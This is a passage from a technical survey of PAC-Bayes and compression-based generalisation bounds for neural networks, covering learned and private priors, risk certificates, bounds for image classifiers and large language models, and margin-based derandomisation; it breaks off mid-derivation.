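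They compared this prior with an approximation to the best one, which they obtained by filling in the missing part of the training set with fresh examples from the same source. For small $\alpha$, the fresh examples brought the prior closer to the trained weights. By $\alpha = 0.4$ this advantage had vanished on all three combinations of network and data they tried, so the partial run alone predicted the trained weights about as well.

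On ten-class MNIST, the best bound was about 0.11, compared with 0.46 for an earlier bound obtained by compressing a trained network. Unlike the 2017 bounds, this one applies to noise around the weights that SGD found, because the mean was not moved afterwards to improve the bound. The bound became looser the longer SGD ran. Networks stopped at a lower training error had weights that were harder to predict from the partial run.

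Dziugaite and colleagues also minimised the bound directly, as in the 2017 work, but started from a learned prior. For a network with two hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST, a prior at the random initialisation gave a bound of 0.303 and a test error of 0.116. A prior learned from 70% of the data gave a bound of 0.031 and a test error of 0.022. For ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, the best bound was about 0.23 with a test error of about 0.20, while ordinary training reached a test error of about 0.16. The bounds in these experiments kept falling as more data went into the prior, up to about 90%.

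### A prior learned with differential privacy

The second legitimate method uses all the data twice and pays a correction instead. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, start from the idea that a prior which hardly depends on any single example reflects the source more than the sample. Differential privacy makes this precise. A randomised algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$. With a prior $P(S)$ chosen by such an algorithm, they prove that

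$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat e(Q)\,\|\,e(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P(S)) + \ln(4\sqrt m/\delta)}{m} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The prior must be very private to be useful. For 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the two extra terms add 0.0056 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the same as 336 nats of divergence would. When $\varepsilon = 1$ they add 0.51, which is enough by itself to raise the bound to 0.40.

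Dziugaite and Roy make the prior private by drawing its centre from a Gibbs distribution, with $\tau$ playing the role of the earlier $\beta$. A single draw is private with $\varepsilon = 2\tau\Delta/m$, where $\Delta$ is the range of the loss. For a loss between 0 and 1 on MNIST, $\tau = 1{,}000$ gives $\varepsilon = 0.033$ and $\tau = 30{,}000$ gives $\varepsilon = 1$, so a private prior can depend only weakly on the training loss.

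Sampling exactly from a Gibbs distribution is impractical for neural networks, so Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of SGD with added Gaussian noise whose long-run distribution approaches the Gibbs distribution. A finite run of SGLD is not known to be private in the required sense. Dziugaite and Roy prove that a slightly weaker bound still holds if the run gets close enough to its long-run distribution, but they could not check this in practice, so their numerical bounds depend on an unverified assumption.

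With $\tau = 1{,}000$ for the prior on MNIST, the privacy penalty was about one percentage point. The posterior came from a second Gibbs distribution with a higher $\tau$. Raising this second $\tau$ lowered the test error but loosened the bound. At $\tau = 3{,}000$, the test error was 0.12 and the bound was 0.21. At 30,000 they were 0.07 and 0.35, and at 100,000 they were 0.06 and 0.65.

These figures are poor guarantees, but they are more interesting when compared with an older bound. In 2013, Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor derived a bound for Gibbs posteriors that replaces the divergence with a function of $\tau$ and $m$. It holds for every source of data, including one with random labels, so it must become vacuous once $\tau$ is high enough for the network to memorise such labels. On MNIST it was 0.26 at $\tau = 3{,}000$ and vacuous at 30,000, although networks trained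 on the true labels did not overfit at that value. Dziugaite and Roy's bound keeps the actual divergence, which can stay smaller when the data are easy to learn.

### Training a network together with its certificate

Data splitting has given much tighter bounds than privacy has. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues developed data splitting into a complete training method in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020). They call the numerical bound that comes with the trained stochastic network a risk certificate.

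The procedure starts with random weights. For a learned prior, it then applies ordinary training on half of the data (70% in some CIFAR-10 runs) and centres the prior on the resulting weights. Learned priors overfitted easily in the experiments, so this stage alone used dropout, which switches off random units during training. The prior has the same noise level on every weight, chosen from seven values between 0.005 and 0.1.

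The posterior starts out equal to the prior. For 100 passes through the data, SGD then adjusts its mean and noise levels, much as in the 2017 algorithm. The training set at this stage includes the examples that shaped the prior. The main objective is

$$\left(\sqrt{\hat L(Q) + \frac c2} + \sqrt{\frac c2}\right)^2,$$

where $c$ is the complexity term and $\hat L$ is the cross-entropy loss, the usual smooth substitute for the error rate. PAC-Bayes bounds need a bounded loss, so they do not let any predicted probability fall below $10^{-5}$ and then rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. The formula comes from a refinement of Pinsker's inequality that is tighter when the true error is below 1/4. With $c = 0.05$ and no training errors, it gives 0.100, compared with 0.158 for the square-root bound and 0.049 for exact inversion.

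They compute the certificate with the same sampling, exact inversion and confidence level as the 2017 work, but only on examples that were not used to train the prior. They also use the certificates to choose the hyperparameters, so they don't need a separate validation set. A union bound over the settings they tried would loosen the certificates very little.

The table gives the tightest certificate for each network and prior. The MNIST networks have ten classes, and the CIFAR-10 networks have about 6, 10 and 13 million weights.

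| Network | Data used for the prior | Certificate | Test error, stochastic network | Test error, prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 0.316 | 0.092 | 0.879 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 0.217 | 0.051 | 0.948 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 0.290 | 0.254 | 0.252 |
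| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 70% | 0.238 | 0.216 | 0.217 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 50% | 0.213 | 0.188 | 0.191 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 70% | 0.176 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 0.195 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.149 |

Learning the prior cuts the fully connected network's certificate by a factor of eleven and its divergence per example from 0.138 to 0.001. The certificate is then 0.8 percentage points above the test error, while the CIFAR-10 certificates are about two to four points above theirs. Some of the published certificates look slightly too low. For the last network, exact inversion using the stated error, divergence and 15,000 remaining images gives 0.171, compared with the published 0.167.

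The last two columns are almost identical in the rows where the prior was learned. The posterior there predicts about as well as the network already trained on half or 70% of the data, so nearly all the learning took place before the PAC-Bayes part of the procedure began.

### Comparison with a test set

If the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is zero and the prior's centre is a network trained on one part of the data and evaluated on another. The PAC-Bayes bound is then equivalent to a held-out test bound, but slightly looser, because its complexity term is $\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)/m$ rather than the $\ln(1/\delta)/m$ of a standard held-out bound for a fixed classifier. With 30,000 examples and $\delta = 0.025$, the two logarithms are 9.5 and 3.7.

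Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* for fourteen published certificates with learned priors, including the eight in the table above. For each one, they calculated a test-set bound for the prior's mean network, treating the examples reserved for the certificate as a test set and using the measured test error as the error on those examples. The test-set bound was tighter in thirteen of the fourteen.

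The test-set bounds for the two MNIST networks were 0.022 and 0.012, compared with certificates of 0.028 and 0.016. For the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network with a prior learned from 70% of the data, the test-set bound was 0.156 and the certificate was 0.167. Picard-Weibel and colleagues assumed 18,000 reserved images in that case, but there were only 15,000. The correct number raises the test-set bound to 0.157, which is still below the certificate. The certificate was lower only on the Electricity dataset, where it was 0.223 and the test-set bound was 0.229.

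Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that certificates correlated well with test error across more than 600 hyperparameter settings on a reduced MNIST training set, and proposed using them to choose between models. The correlation is less surprising when the prior is learned and the posterior barely moves from it. The certificate is then mostly a held-out error plus a small margin, and held-out error should correlate with test error.

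Dziugaite and colleagues had answered the objection in advance. They wrote that a held-out bound shows only that a classifier generalises, whereas a bound with a learned prior covers a posterior that depends on the entire sample. The learned-prior bound can also support an argument about stability, since it is small only if training on the remaining data moves the weights a short distance. This is a fair defence of their 0.11 bound on MNIST, whose posterior is centred on the weights SGD reached on all the data. It is much weaker for certificates whose posterior is very close to the prior. Even for the 0.11 bound, stability explains only the step from the partly trained network to the fully trained one, not the partly trained network's low error.

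García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, accept the objection. They regard learned priors on CIFAR-10 as equivalent to a train/test split with added complexity, and return to priors centred on random weights. One of their contributions is a closed-form bound,

$$e(Q) \le \hat e(Q) + c + \sqrt{2\,\hat e(Q)\,c},$$

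which is always at least as tight as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' quadratic form. With $c = 0.05$ and no training errors, it gives 0.050, almost the exact value. They also show how to compute the gradient of the exactly inverted bound, so that training can minimise it without any closed-form approximation. Both improvements help the optimiser to find a better posterior. They cannot tighten the certificate for a posterior one already has, because exact inversion was always available for that.

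García-Pérez and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks. That description leaves out certificates with learned priors, such as those of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

### How much of the prior must be good

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also make a more general argument, which applies to priors chosen without data. Most PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the posterior only through its average training error and its divergence from the prior. For these bounds, they prove that the best value any posterior can achieve depends only on how training error is distributed among networks drawn from the prior. Among networks with the same training error, redistributing the posterior's probability in the same proportions as the prior's leaves the average training error unchanged and cannot raise the divergence. Finding the best posterior therefore only requires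 choosing how much probability to give each level of error.

The number of weights therefore matters only through its effect on this distribution. This may explain why the divergences tended to fall as the CIFAR-10 networks got deeper, a result that had puzzled Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. A deeper network's learned prior already has a lower error, so there is less to gain by moving the posterior away from it.

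A good bound needs a prior that puts enough probability on networks with very low training error, even if the prior's average error is high. Picard-Weibel and colleagues describe a case with 500 training examples and two classifiers, one perfect on the training data and one wrong half the time. A prior that gives each classifier probability 1/2 has an average error of 0.25, yet the best posterior gets a bound of 0.062. A prior concentrated on a single classifier with a training error of 0.1 has a lower average error but gets a bound of only 0.155.

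To put a number on "enough", they use a bound due to Olivier Catoni,

$$e(Q) \le \hat e(Q) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \lambda\ln\frac1\delta + \frac{1}{8m\lambda},$$

where one fixes $\lambda > 0$ in advance. Reaching a target $G$ requires the prior to put a probability of roughly $e^{-2G^2m}/\delta$ on good networks. For a bound of 0.015 with 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.035$, this is $5.3\times10^{-11}$ on networks with less than 1% training error.

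They argue that an uninformed prior would not reach even that small amount. If a prior already sorted the MNIST digits perfectly into 20 equal clusters, two for each digit, and only had to guess each cluster's label, the probability of an error below 1.65% would be about $1.9\times10^{-20}$, which is far too low. If it guessed each image's label separately, the probability would be below $10^{-50{,}000}$.

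The threshold, however, depends strongly on the choice of bound. Catoni's bound with a fixed $\lambda$ is loose when the training error is small. If a prior puts probability $f$ on networks with no training errors, restricting it to those networks gives a posterior with divergence $\ln(1/f)$ from the prior. Inverting the kl exactly then gives a bound of at most 0.015 if $f$ is at least about $10^{-390}$. A prior that sorts the digits into 400 pure clusters and guesses a label for each gets every label right with probability $10^{-400}$, which gives a bound of 0.0154. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound would relax their requirement, but they do not calculate by how much. Their specific claim that such cluster-guessing priors fall short is therefore an artefact of the bound they analysed.

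A prior that guesses each image's label independently fits all 60,000 labels with probability $10^{-60{,}000}$, and the bound is then 0.90, the error of guessing among ten classes. For a bound below 0.90, the prior must already favour functions that treat similar images alike. The bound measures this preference but does not explain where it comes from. A Gaussian prior on the weights does not guarantee this preference. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that in very wide fully connected networks with suitably scaled random weights, the output becomes insensitive to the input as the number of layers grows.

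They conclude that bounds with learned priors show that a network generalises but give little insight into why. They see more promise in data-independent priors that favour compressible networks. Such priors have given tight bounds for deep networks, but they attribute this success to the idea of compression rather than to PAC-Bayes theory.

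## Bounds from compressing networks, up to ImageNet and language models

A prior can favour compressible networks without using any training data if it is based on a code, fixed in advance, that writes each network as a string of bits. Hinton and van Camp observed that a weight that tolerates noise can be stored in fewer bits. Suppose a weight lies in a range of length 1, and the network still works when the weight is off by up to 0.01 in either direction. A grid with spacing 0.02 has 50 possible values, and storing one of them takes $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits. Uniform noise of up to 0.01 in either direction, with a uniform prior over the whole range, gives a KL divergence of $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$ nats, which is equal to 5.6 bits.

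### From code length to error bound

Let $\ell(h)$ be the number of bits in the code for network $h$. If no string in the code is the beginning of another, the values $2^{-\ell(h)}$ add up to at most 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities. A posterior concentrated on the single network $h$ then has divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \ln\frac{1}{P(h)} = \ell(h)\ln 2.$$

If the strings do not mark their own ends, encoding the length adds a negligible term of roughly $2\ln\ell(h)$. Unlike a smooth prior, this discrete prior means the bound can cover one fixed network without noise.

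A 400 KB network takes 3.2 million bits. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the square-root penalty is $\sqrt{3.2\ln 2/(2\times 1.28)} \approx 0.93$. Exact inversion gives 0.82 if the network makes no training errors. These guarantees are weak even though the file is small, at 2.5 bits per image compared with about ten bits for a label from 1,000 classes.

### Compression through noise stability

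Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, studied how noise tolerance makes a deep network compressible. They injected Gaussian noise into one layer of a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, at 10% of the size of the layer's input, and found that its relative effect shrank rapidly in the layers above. A trained weight matrix $A$ amplifies its real inputs more than it amplifies random vectors. Arora and colleagues measure this by the layer cushion, the largest $\mu$ for which

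$$\mu\,\|A\|_F\,\|x\| \le \|Ax\|$$

holds for every input $x$ that the training set produces at that layer. Here $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The matrix's sensitivity to Gaussian noise is $1/\mu^2$.

The compression method replaces a layer's weight matrix $A$ with its inner products with $k$ random matrices of $+1$s and $-1$s, which are fixed before seeing the data. Weighting each random matrix by its inner product and averaging gives an approximation to $A$. The approximation error resembles Gaussian noise, so later layers damp it. A larger cushion allows a smaller $k$.

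For one late layer of VGG-19, this reduced 2.36 million weights to about 23,000 effective parameters. But the sixth layer needed 3.5 million effective parameters, nearly six times its number of weights and far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The bound was therefore vacuous, even with constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth left out. It was still many orders of magnitude below earlier bounds based on norms. The cushion was larger in a network trained on true labels than in one trained on shuffled labels, so it depends on what the network learned.

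### The first ImageNet bound

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied existing compression methods to a small version of MobileNet, an architecture designed for phones, and measured the size of the resulting file. They removed 67% of the network's weights, then restricted the rest to a short list of shared values. The file records which weights remain, the list of values, and which value each remaining weight takes. Compression reduced the network from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB.

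They then used robustness to perturbations to reduce the effective size further. The posterior adds Gaussian noise to the remaining weights, but not enough to harm the predictions. The prior is a mixture of Gaussians centred on all the networks that the code can describe, with higher probability on those with shorter codes. If the noise makes neighbouring values on the list hard to tell apart, many codes describe nearly the same stochastic network, and their prior probabilities add up. This reduced the effective size by 102 KiB, to 350 KiB.

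That is 1.55 nats per training image. The stochastic network misclassified 35% of the training images, and solving $\mathrm{kl}(0.35\,\|\,p) = 1.55$ gives $p = 0.965$, the bound that Zhou and colleagues report. Without the saving from noise, the same calculation gives 0.983. The square-root form would give 1.23, so the result also depended on using a version of the theorem that stays tight when the divergence is large. The bound on how often the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses was 0.89. On MNIST, a compressed LeNet-5 with an effective size of 6.23 KiB had a bound of 0.46.

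An error bound of 0.965 is barely better than the 0.999 error of random guessing, and Zhou and colleagues present it as evidence that compressibility matters, not as a useful guarantee. They also prove that a training procedure that overfits cannot produce networks with short codes on average. To test this, they trained 56-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of random labels, then pruned them. Even with completely random labels, removing half of the weights barely reduced training accuracy, so the fact that a network can be moderately pruned is not evidence that it generalises. When more than half of the weights were removed, training accuracy fell faster for the networks trained with more random labels.

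### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, obtained much shorter codes by restricting the network before training. They write its $D$ weights as

$$w = w_0 + Pv,$$

where $w_0$ is the random initialisation, $P$ is a fixed random matrix, and $v$ is a vector of only $d$ numbers. Training changes only $v$. A random seed is enough to regenerate $w_0$ and $P$, so the code needs to contain only $v$.

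Next they restrict each entry of $v$ to one of $L$ levels, and continue training so that the entries and the levels adjust to each other. Arithmetic coding then uses fewer bits for common levels than for rare ones. The total length is at most about

$$dH + L\,(16 + \log_2 d) + 2 \text{ bits},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the levels, the average number of bits per entry. For example, 1,000 entries at 2.5 bits each, with seven levels, take about 2,700 bits, or a third of a kilobyte. Lotfi and colleagues try several values of $d$ and $L$ and include the choice in the code, which adds only a few bits. The code can thus adapt to the task, since harder tasks need a larger $d$.

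The table shows the bounds on classification error. In the last column, $w_0$ is a network already trained on another dataset.

| Dataset | Earlier bound | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.217 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.465 | 0.328 | 0.282 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.899 | 0.582 | 0.351 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet | 0.965 | 0.935 | – |

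Lotfi and colleagues obtained the earlier bounds for FashionMNIST and the two CIFAR datasets by running Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' method themselves. Their MNIST comparison omits the 2019 work on Kronecker flows, which had bounds of 0.100 to 0.108 for LeNet-5 with noisy weights. Compression therefore had no clear advantage on MNIST, but it did on harder datasets. With priors learned from part of the data, Lotfi and colleagues' bounds fell to 0.166 on CIFAR-10 and 0.409 on ImageNet. But they argue, as Picard-Weibel and colleagues did later, that such bounds explain little.

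The ImageNet code took 46.3 KB, about an eighth of Zhou and colleagues' effective size, but the bound fell by only three percentage points. The size and the bound together imply that the compressed network misclassifies about 73% of its training images. The code is short partly because the network has learned much less than an ordinary one.

Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether changing the data changed the bound. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had a better bound than a fully connected one with the same number of weights, about 500,000. Convolutional networks rely on neighbouring pixels being related, and shuffling the pixels removed the convolutional network's advantage. With shuffled labels, the bound was 1 for both networks at every $d$. These tests support compressibility as part of an explanation, since they change the structure of the data while keeping the networks the same.

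Lotfi and colleagues also replaced SGD with gradient descent on the whole training set, which removes the randomness of mini-batches. The bound changed from 0.1155 to 0.112 on MNIST and from 0.747 to 0.753 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the randomness of SGD is not needed to explain generalisation. The experiment is less informative about ordinary training, where the optimiser can move all the weights and reach many more solutions.

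### Language models, one document at a time

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, and the tokens in a text depend on one another, so the usual bounds do not apply directly.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat each whole document as one example, with its average loss in bits per token. To limit the loss, they mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

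$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{model}}(x) + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss on any token is at most about 19 bits, and the mixing raises it by at most 0.15 bits. $\alpha$ is chosen after training, and the choice is counted as part of the code.

There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the code had to be very short. Lotfi and colleagues started from LoRA, which represents the change in a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, and restricted the entries of those matrices to a random subspace. They used this to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on web pages. The bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The bound on the error rate in predicting the next token was 96.4%.

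The certified, compressed model predicts text too poorly for practical use. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1,500 tokens, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary GPT-2 had a loss of 4.35 bits per token, equivalent to about 20 tokens, but its bound was vacuous at 70.76 bits.

Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models had better bounds, but the evidence is thin. Across five model sizes from 124 to 849 million weights, the bounds ranged only from 11.95 to 12.12 bits and did not fall steadily with size. The bounds on next-token error showed no clear trend.

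### Language models, one token at a time

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, use the number of tokens as $m$. For each token, consider the difference between the actual loss and its expected value given the preceding text. This difference averages zero whatever came before, so the sum of the differences forms a martingale. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a sum can stray from zero, much as if its terms were independent. The result is

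$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss on token } i \,\big|\, \text{preceding text}\big] \le \text{training loss} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of the smoothed loss.

The left-hand side is the loss when every context is kept from the data and only the next token is redrawn, not the loss on new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a low value still requires generalisation, because many contexts allow several plausible continuations. They also estimated this quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of about 98% with accuracy on other tasks. But almost anything that improves with model size would correlate with accuracy across these models.

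With so many more data points, rounding the weights of a trained model compresses it enough to give a non-vacuous bound. The LLaMA2 rows below use a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Certified version | Loss | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | trained in a subspace | new documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | rounded after training | new tokens, same contexts | 7.61 | 15.62 |
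| GPT-2, 774 million | rounded after training | new tokens, same contexts | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 2 bits per weight | new tokens, same contexts | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 2 bits per weight | new tokens, same contexts | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 2 bits per weight | new tokens, same contexts | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These models write good text. They are rounded copies of the models people used, with the smoothing added, and the 2-bit versions of LLaMA2 were already publicly available. For a table that predicts each token from the one before, the same method gives a bound of 10.5 bits, and tables with longer contexts do worse because they take too many bits to store. The GPT-2 bound of 7.6 bits therefore reflects more than statistics of adjacent tokens.

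Within each family, larger models have worse bounds. At two bits per weight, the penalty on next-token error, which ranges from 0 to 1, is about 0.06 for 7 billion weights and 0.20 for 70 billion. The reported bounds, 47.5% and 58.3%, differ by less than the penalties do, so the larger model probably makes fewer mistakes, but the reduction is too small to offset the added penalty for its longer code.

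### Bounds that improve with scale

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so keeping the amount of data fixed may be the wrong comparison. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, considered models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing. They bound the same kind of loss, with contexts fixed and next tokens redrawn, for a smoothed and rounded model. The bound exceeds the original model's training loss by

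$$C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{(rise in training loss from rounding)}.$$

Here $C$ is essentially the code length in nats per token, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies around the model's own expectation. The important improvement is in the first term, which previously grew with $\sqrt C$. This improvement is large when $C$ is small.

With 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, $C$ is about 0.14 for any model size. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the first term is 1.5 nats per token and the smoothing term $\sqrt{2C}$ is 0.5, while random guessing has a loss of 10.8. Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it did not round properly. As the models grew, the variation in the loss and the increase in loss from rounding both fell,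 and so did the bound. However, the two largest terms stayed constant, so the bound on the generalisation gap improved only modestly.

A stronger trend requires $C$ itself to fall. Finzi and colleagues estimated how much information a model holds by adding up, over all of training, how far the loss on each new token exceeded the final model's loss on that token. This estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. It exceeded 4 bits per weight for all the Pythia models, but should fall below that at around 20 billion weights. The estimate depends on approximating the shortest description of the data given the model, so bounds based on it are not strict guarantees. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that they derive low complexity from the shape of the training curve without explaining that shape.

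### Results from 2026

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a valid code whose length does not depend on the number of weights. A sender with a strong teacher model wants to transmit a student model. Sender and receiver start with identical students and the same random seed. At each step, the student generates candidate batches of text, and the sender transmits the index of one candidate, chosen so that the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution. Both sides then train their students on that batch. The index takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so it is short when they nearly agree. As in Hinton and van Camp's scheme, the code saves bits because it doesn't matter which random sample the receiver gets.

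The code length was close to 1 bit per weight for models trained on the compute-optimal amount of text. Going from 4 bits to 1 would reduce the two largest terms in Finzi and colleagues' formula from about 2.0 nats to 0.6. Qiu and colleagues report that their bounds for billion-parameter models are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding would be even if rounding caused no loss of accuracy. Larger models also had shorter codes at equal loss, which was not true of rounding. The bounds apply to the student, which keeps its full-precision weights and closely tracks the teacher's loss but is a different network.

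Another way to shorten the code is to describe only what fine-tuning changes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) does this for models trained by trial and error on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang trained a strong model, distilled it into a tiny adjustment to the base model, and rounded the adjustment. An adjustment of 200 bits and 10,000 training problems would give a penalty of about nine percentage points. Their bounds apply to accuracy on new problems, which is closer to what users care about than next-token loss. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' measured accuracy and 9–51% above the base model's. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the accuracy of standard fine-tuning. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees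 for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) also uses a description-length prior, for models that evaluate text. As with priors learned from part of the data, a small bound on a fine-tuned model explains only the last step of learning. The bound also requires that the base model was not trained on the problems used to compute it.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) derived a complexity measure from the area under the training curve. They trained a network on growing portions of the data, added up its losses on each next portion, and subtracted the final network's loss on the same data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the measure correlated above 0.9 with the generalisation gap. However, each loss comes from a network that has not yet trained on that portion, so the measure is largely a sum of held-out losses. One would expect it to track the gap whether or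 not compression explains generalisation.

### How much of the perturbation argument remains

Adding noise to the weights shortened Zhou and colleagues' code by 23%. The 2022 subspace bounds add no noise, and tolerance to perturbation matters only because the network must still work after its trained numbers are rounded to a few levels. Most of the saving comes from leaving the network at its initial weights in all directions outside the subspace, which adds nothing to the code length. A Gaussian posterior shortens the code in a similar way when an insensitive weight keeps the prior's full width.

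In Finzi and colleagues' bound, the rise in training loss from rounding the weights replaces expected sharpness, although the rounding is chosen rather than random. They argue that larger models tolerate coarser rounding if the eigenvalues of the Hessian decay quickly, and they measured such a decay. But the rounding method that their argument requires takes too much computation to run, and they could not explain why the eigenvalues decay this way. Requential coding does not perturb the weights, so tolerance to noise is only one source of short codes, and the best recent bounds do not need it.

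### From the compressed network to the original

Arora and colleagues point out that their bound applies only to the compressed network, and in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues left a bound for the original network as an open question. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, extended Arora and colleagues' bounds to the original network. In classification, the original network's error is also at most the compressed network's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. This is useful only if they rarely disagree, and one can estimate how often they do from unlabelled images.

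*Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, argues that when a bound is tight only because it allows a high training error, it measures the quality of the compression scheme rather than explaining why the original network generalises. This objection is hard to answer for the subspace networks, which are trained separately under a severe restriction and perform far worse than ordinary networks on ImageNet and in language modelling. *Position* also found that the divergence in the 2022 bounds hardly changed as the training set grew, but this is not necessarily a fault, since a good rule need not get longer with more examples.

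The objection is weaker against bounds for rounded language models, whose predictions are much closer to the originals'. But these bounds don't address the puzzle of networks with more weights than training examples. The LLaMA2 calculation with 7 billion weights uses about 170 tokens per weight, and Finzi and colleagues' models have 20. Even the simple counting argument, with 32 bits per weight, gives an informative bound on error rates at around eleven independent examples per weight. Treating tokens as the examples, with their contexts fixed, removes most of the overparameterisation but leaves open how well the model predicts in new contexts.

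## Bounds for the unperturbed network

Dziugaite and Roy's bounds cover a stochastic network, but people deploy fixed networks. The fixed networks found by SGD made only about half as many test errors as the stochastic ones. Gaussian noise assigns probability zero to any single weight vector, so the trained weights could in principle perform badly without affecting the bound, as long as the weights around them perform well. Derandomisation means turning the guarantee for the stochastic network into one for a fixed network.

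One simple method is to take a majority vote over many draws from $Q$. If the vote gets an example wrong, at least half of the draws do too, so the error of the vote is at most twice $e(Q)$. For Dziugaite and Roy's first network, this raises the bound from 0.161 to 0.322. But each prediction requires evaluating many networks, and the bound still does not apply to the network with the trained weights. Bounding that network's error requires knowing how much the noise changes its outputs.

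### From margins to a fixed network

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) uses the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Let $\hat e_\gamma(w)$ be the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise $\nu$ moves every score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input. If we keep only the draws of $\nu$ that meet this condition, the noisy networks' margins are within $\gamma/2$ of the fixed network's, because a margin is a difference between two scores.

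Wherever the fixed network errs, its margin is zero or negative, so each remaining noisy network has a margin below $\gamma/2$ there. The fixed network's error on new data is therefore at most the rate at which the noisy networks have margins below $\gamma/2$. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds this rate by the corresponding rate on the training data plus a complexity term. Finally, wherever a noisy network has a training margin of at most $\gamma/2$, the fixed network has one below $\gamma$. Discarding up to half of the draws roughly doubles the divergence at most, and the result is

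$$e(w) \le \hat e_\gamma(w) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+\nu\,\|\,P)+\ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}}.$$

The noise now appears only in the proof and in the divergence. More noise still gives a smaller bound, but the $\gamma/4$ condition limits how much one can add.

### How far noise can move the outputs

To find that limit, Neyshabur and colleagues bound the change in the outputs of a network with $D$ layers of rectified linear units. The spectral norm $\|W_i\|_2$ of a layer's weight matrix is the most by which it can stretch any vector. Let $U_i$ be the noise added to layer $i$, and let $B$ be the length of the longest possible input. If $\|U_i\|_2 \le \|W_i\|_2/D$ in every layer, then

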